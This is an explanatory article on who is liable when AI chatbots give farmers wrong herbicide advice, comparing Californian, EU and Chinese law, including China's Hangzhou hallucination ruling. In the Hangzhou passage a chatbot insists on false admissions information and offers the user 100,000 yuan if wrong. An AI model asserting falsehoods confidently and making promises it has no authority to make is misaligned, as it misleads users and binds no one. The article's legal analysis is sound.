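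The EU's 2009 directive on the sustainable use of pesticides requires member states to train and certify advisers, sellers and professional users, but it doesn't require advisers to write their recommendations down. A separate EU regulation requires professional users to keep records of what they sprayed for at least three years.

| | California adviser | EU adviser | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
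| Licence | Exams and further training | Certificate after training | None |
| Written advice | Signed, before spraying | No EU-wide duty | Written, but nobody signs it |
| Records | Adviser keeps advice for one year | Farmer keeps spray records for three years | Depends on the app and the user |
| Insurance | Not a licence condition | Some countries, such as France, require it | No duty to insure |
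| If careless | Farmer can sue, and state can revoke licence | Depends on national law | Mostly untested |

It is unclear whether a chatbot's provider needs a Californian licence. The definition covers any "person" who offers a recommendation, and a company can be a person. General information isn't a recommendation, but a spray plan for a named field might be. Providers are therefore most likely to need a licence for the most specific answers, which farmers often find the most useful.

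### The label binds whoever sprays

In the United States, the EU and China, the person who applies a pesticide has to follow its label, no matter who recommended the product. A farmer who sprays a herbicide on a crop the label doesn't list breaks the rules even if a chatbot recommended it, and the chatbot's provider can use the violation against the farmer in court.

The seller has duties too. In California, a pesticide dealer may not knowingly sell a product for a use that isn't on its label. For each sale, the dealer must keep either the adviser's written recommendation or a statement that the dealer neither made nor received one. Chinese regulations require sellers to ask about the pest problem and explain which crops a product is for. Wu might therefore have a claim against the shop, especially if he told the seller he was spraying sesame.

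### Proving a claim

A farmer who sues over careless advice generally has to prove that the adviser owed him a duty of care, was at fault, and caused damage that cost him money.

A paid crop adviser clearly owes clients a duty of care, but the provider of a general chatbot can argue that it never agreed to act as an agronomist. That argument is weaker for a company that offers a chatbot to its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A farm supplier whose chatbot recommends the supplier's products could face a similar ruling.

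A wrong answer doesn't prove fault, because even a careful provider's model makes mistakes. The farmer has to show what a careful provider would have done differently, such as checking the crop against a pesticide register. Test results and incident logs like those in an assurance case could help, if the farmer can get them.

To prove causation, the farmer has to show that the answer led him to spray and that the spray killed the crop. The provider may blame the dose, the weather or the shop. Wu still had his conversation, but a farmer who has deleted his may have little evidence, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer. A farmer can save the conversation, keep the containers and leave a small patch unsprayed. If the patch survives, that is good evidence that the spray killed the rest.

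Compensation covers the farmer's net loss, which is usually less than the value of the lost harvest. Suppose the crop would have sold for 1,000. If the farmer saves 150 in harvesting costs and earns 200 from a replacement crop, the net loss is 650.

A disclaimer can weaken a farmer's claim by making reliance on the answer look unreasonable. The provider's terms may also limit how much it pays. EU rules on unfair contract terms protect people acting outside their trade, so they usually don't protect a farmer asking about a crop he sells. In China, a contract can't exclude liability for property damage caused by gross negligence, but gross negligence is hard to prove. Even if the disclaimer fails, a court may reduce the award because the farmer didn't read the label.

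These obstacles compound. If a farmer has a 70% chance of proving each of the four points, and the chances are independent, he wins 24% of the time. Suppose the court would also halve his award because he ignored the label. Suing over a loss of 150,000 yuan, like Wu's, would then be worthwhile on average only if it cost less than 18,000 yuan. For a farmer who lost half a hectare instead of ten, the limit would be 900 yuan.

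### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou case mentioned with Wu's loss is China's first ruling on liability for an AI hallucination. According to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

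The judges held that the offer didn't bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company hadn't used the chatbot to make a promise. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's assurance that a spray is "guaranteed safe" wouldn't be a guarantee from its provider.

The court also treated the chatbot as a service and not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The judges reasoned that:

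- a general chatbot has no specific use or workable quality standard
- the information it generates isn't usually highly dangerous
- the provider can't adequately foresee or control its answers
- liability without fault could hold back the industry

The point about danger is less convincing for herbicide doses than for university campuses.

Under the ruling, providers must still block illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard accuracy measures. They don't have to guarantee that every answer is right. This company had notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval, so the judges found no fault. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed an application or lost money.

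Wu would have a better case than Liang. His crop died, so he could show a loss. The crop was also his property, whereas Liang complained only of financial harm, which the court did not treat as wrongful in itself. The duty to warn may help Wu most. Lawyers Song and Wang explain in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) that providers must give conspicuous, timely warnings on professional questions involving personal or property safety. A herbicide plan for ten hectares seems to raise such a question, and the reports of Wu's case mention only a general warning in small print.

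The farmer could still lose. The provider could argue that its accuracy measures were normal for the industry and that he ignored the pesticide label. Other Chinese courts also don't have to follow the Hangzhou ruling.

### EU law covers software but not most commercial crops

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to pay when a defective product injures someone or damages property that the directive covers, even if they were careful. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use online for free.

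The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the start a day earlier than the original text, which said "after 9 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Member states must also put the directive into national law, and by August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

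The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a farmer who grows sesame entirely for sale can't claim for the crop. Companies can't claim at all. A family that eats some of its maize and sells the rest has a stronger case, because the directive covers an individual's property if its use is partly private. Courts would have to decide whether this coverage extends to the whole field or only the family's share. If bad mixing instructions poisoned a farmer, he could claim for his injury and lost income even if he couldn't claim for his crop.

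A farmer with a partly private crop would face another problem, because the directive's introduction states that information, such as the content of e-books, isn't a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though one of its columns told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction.

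A chatbot's provider could argue that a wrong herbicide dose is the same kind of mistake. The farmer could reply that an e-book's text is fixed, while the chatbot's software generated this answer for him. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, the directive also makes the manufacturer responsible for any harm that behaviour causes. Both arguments are plausible, and courts have not yet decided between them.

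If the directive does apply, the provider can't rely on a warning alone to make a defective product safe, or on contract terms to exclude liability. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the provider refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the farmer may only need to show that a defect was likely. The court can still reduce the award if the farmer was partly at fault.

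### Farm advice is not high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which don't include chatbots that give ordinary farm advice. AI can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. In *The EU AI Act and the Food System*, Val (2025) found that this rule matters most for farm vehicles and machinery. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) recognize property damage as a danger but exclude purely financial loss. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, yield forecasting would not count as a safety component. AI that controls a sprayer might qualify, but a chatbot that only writes a spray plan would not.

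The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Farm advice isn't on the full list given by the law firm Arthur Cox, which reports that the rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027.

This classification also affects what a farmer can prove. High-risk systems must be able to log their activity, and under the product liability directive a court presumes a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. The AI Act doesn't require logging for a farm chatbot, so the farmer can't rely on that presumption. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in some cases, mostly those involving high-risk systems.

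### Insurance and compensation funds

A provider can insure itself against claims. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for chatbot errors in 2025, while some American insurers moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Liability insurance pays only when the provider is liable, so it doesn't help a farmer who can't prove his case.

No well-known scheme compensates farmers for bad AI advice regardless of fault. The EU directive allows member states to set up funds for victims of defective products who can't get compensation from anyone, preferably without public money. A similar fund for farm advice might be affordable. Suppose a service has a million users, its advice ruins the crop of one in every 1,000 each year, and the average loss is $500. Compensating those farmers would cost 50 cents per user per year. That is a lot for a service that costs less than $1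 per farmer to run, but if the harm were ten times rarer, the cost would be 5 cents.

Nobody knows the real rate, so an insurer would struggle to set a price. Large farms would also need a cap or a higher premium, since one loss the size of Wu's would cost as much as 40 of these smaller ones.

### Should providers have to pay?

One argument is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most easily. Suppose a provider can look up a crop in a pesticide register for one cent per plan, while a farmer needs 20 minutes to find and read the label. Making the provider pay when it recommends a herbicide that isn't registered for the crop gives it a good reason to build the lookup. EU legislators go further in the directive's introduction, calling liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technology.

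Farmers can prevent some errors more easily than AI providers can. A farmer may be the only one who knows what he sprayed last month, and he can test a mixture on a small strip first. If providers had to pay for every loss, he would have less reason to tell the model about the earlier spraying or to run the test.

The argument against strict liability is that providers might stop giving advice. Xiao Wan, a senior judge at the Hangzhou court, warned in a comment published with the ruling that excessive liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. She prefers a fault standard because courts can adjust it as the technology develops.

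The risk is greatest for free services. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 farmers, and 300 gain $20 each while one loses $500. The farmers are $5,500 better off overall. But the provider receives none of the $6,000 in gains, and under strict liability it would have to pay the $500. It might reasonably stop answering pesticide questions, which would leave many farmers with no adviser.

It is uncertain how many providers would withdraw. A large technology company might accept the cost to keep its users, while a non-profit with a small budget might not. A provider could also keep answering questions about planting and fertilizer but refer pesticide questions to an extension officer, where one is available.

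A narrower rule could keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The provider would pay for losses that a basic check would have prevented, such as damage from recommending the wrong herbicide for a crop the farmer had named. It wouldn't pay for other errors if it had made the check, saved the conversation and given a specific warning. This rule would have given Wu a strong claim without making his app's provider cover every crop loss.

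The Hangzhou court's fault standard could eventually require chatbot providers to check pesticide registers, because it holds them to the accuracy measures that are normal in the industry. Once most chatbots check the registers, a provider whose chatbot doesn't will be at fault. Until then, a provider can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, so legislators may have to require the check first.
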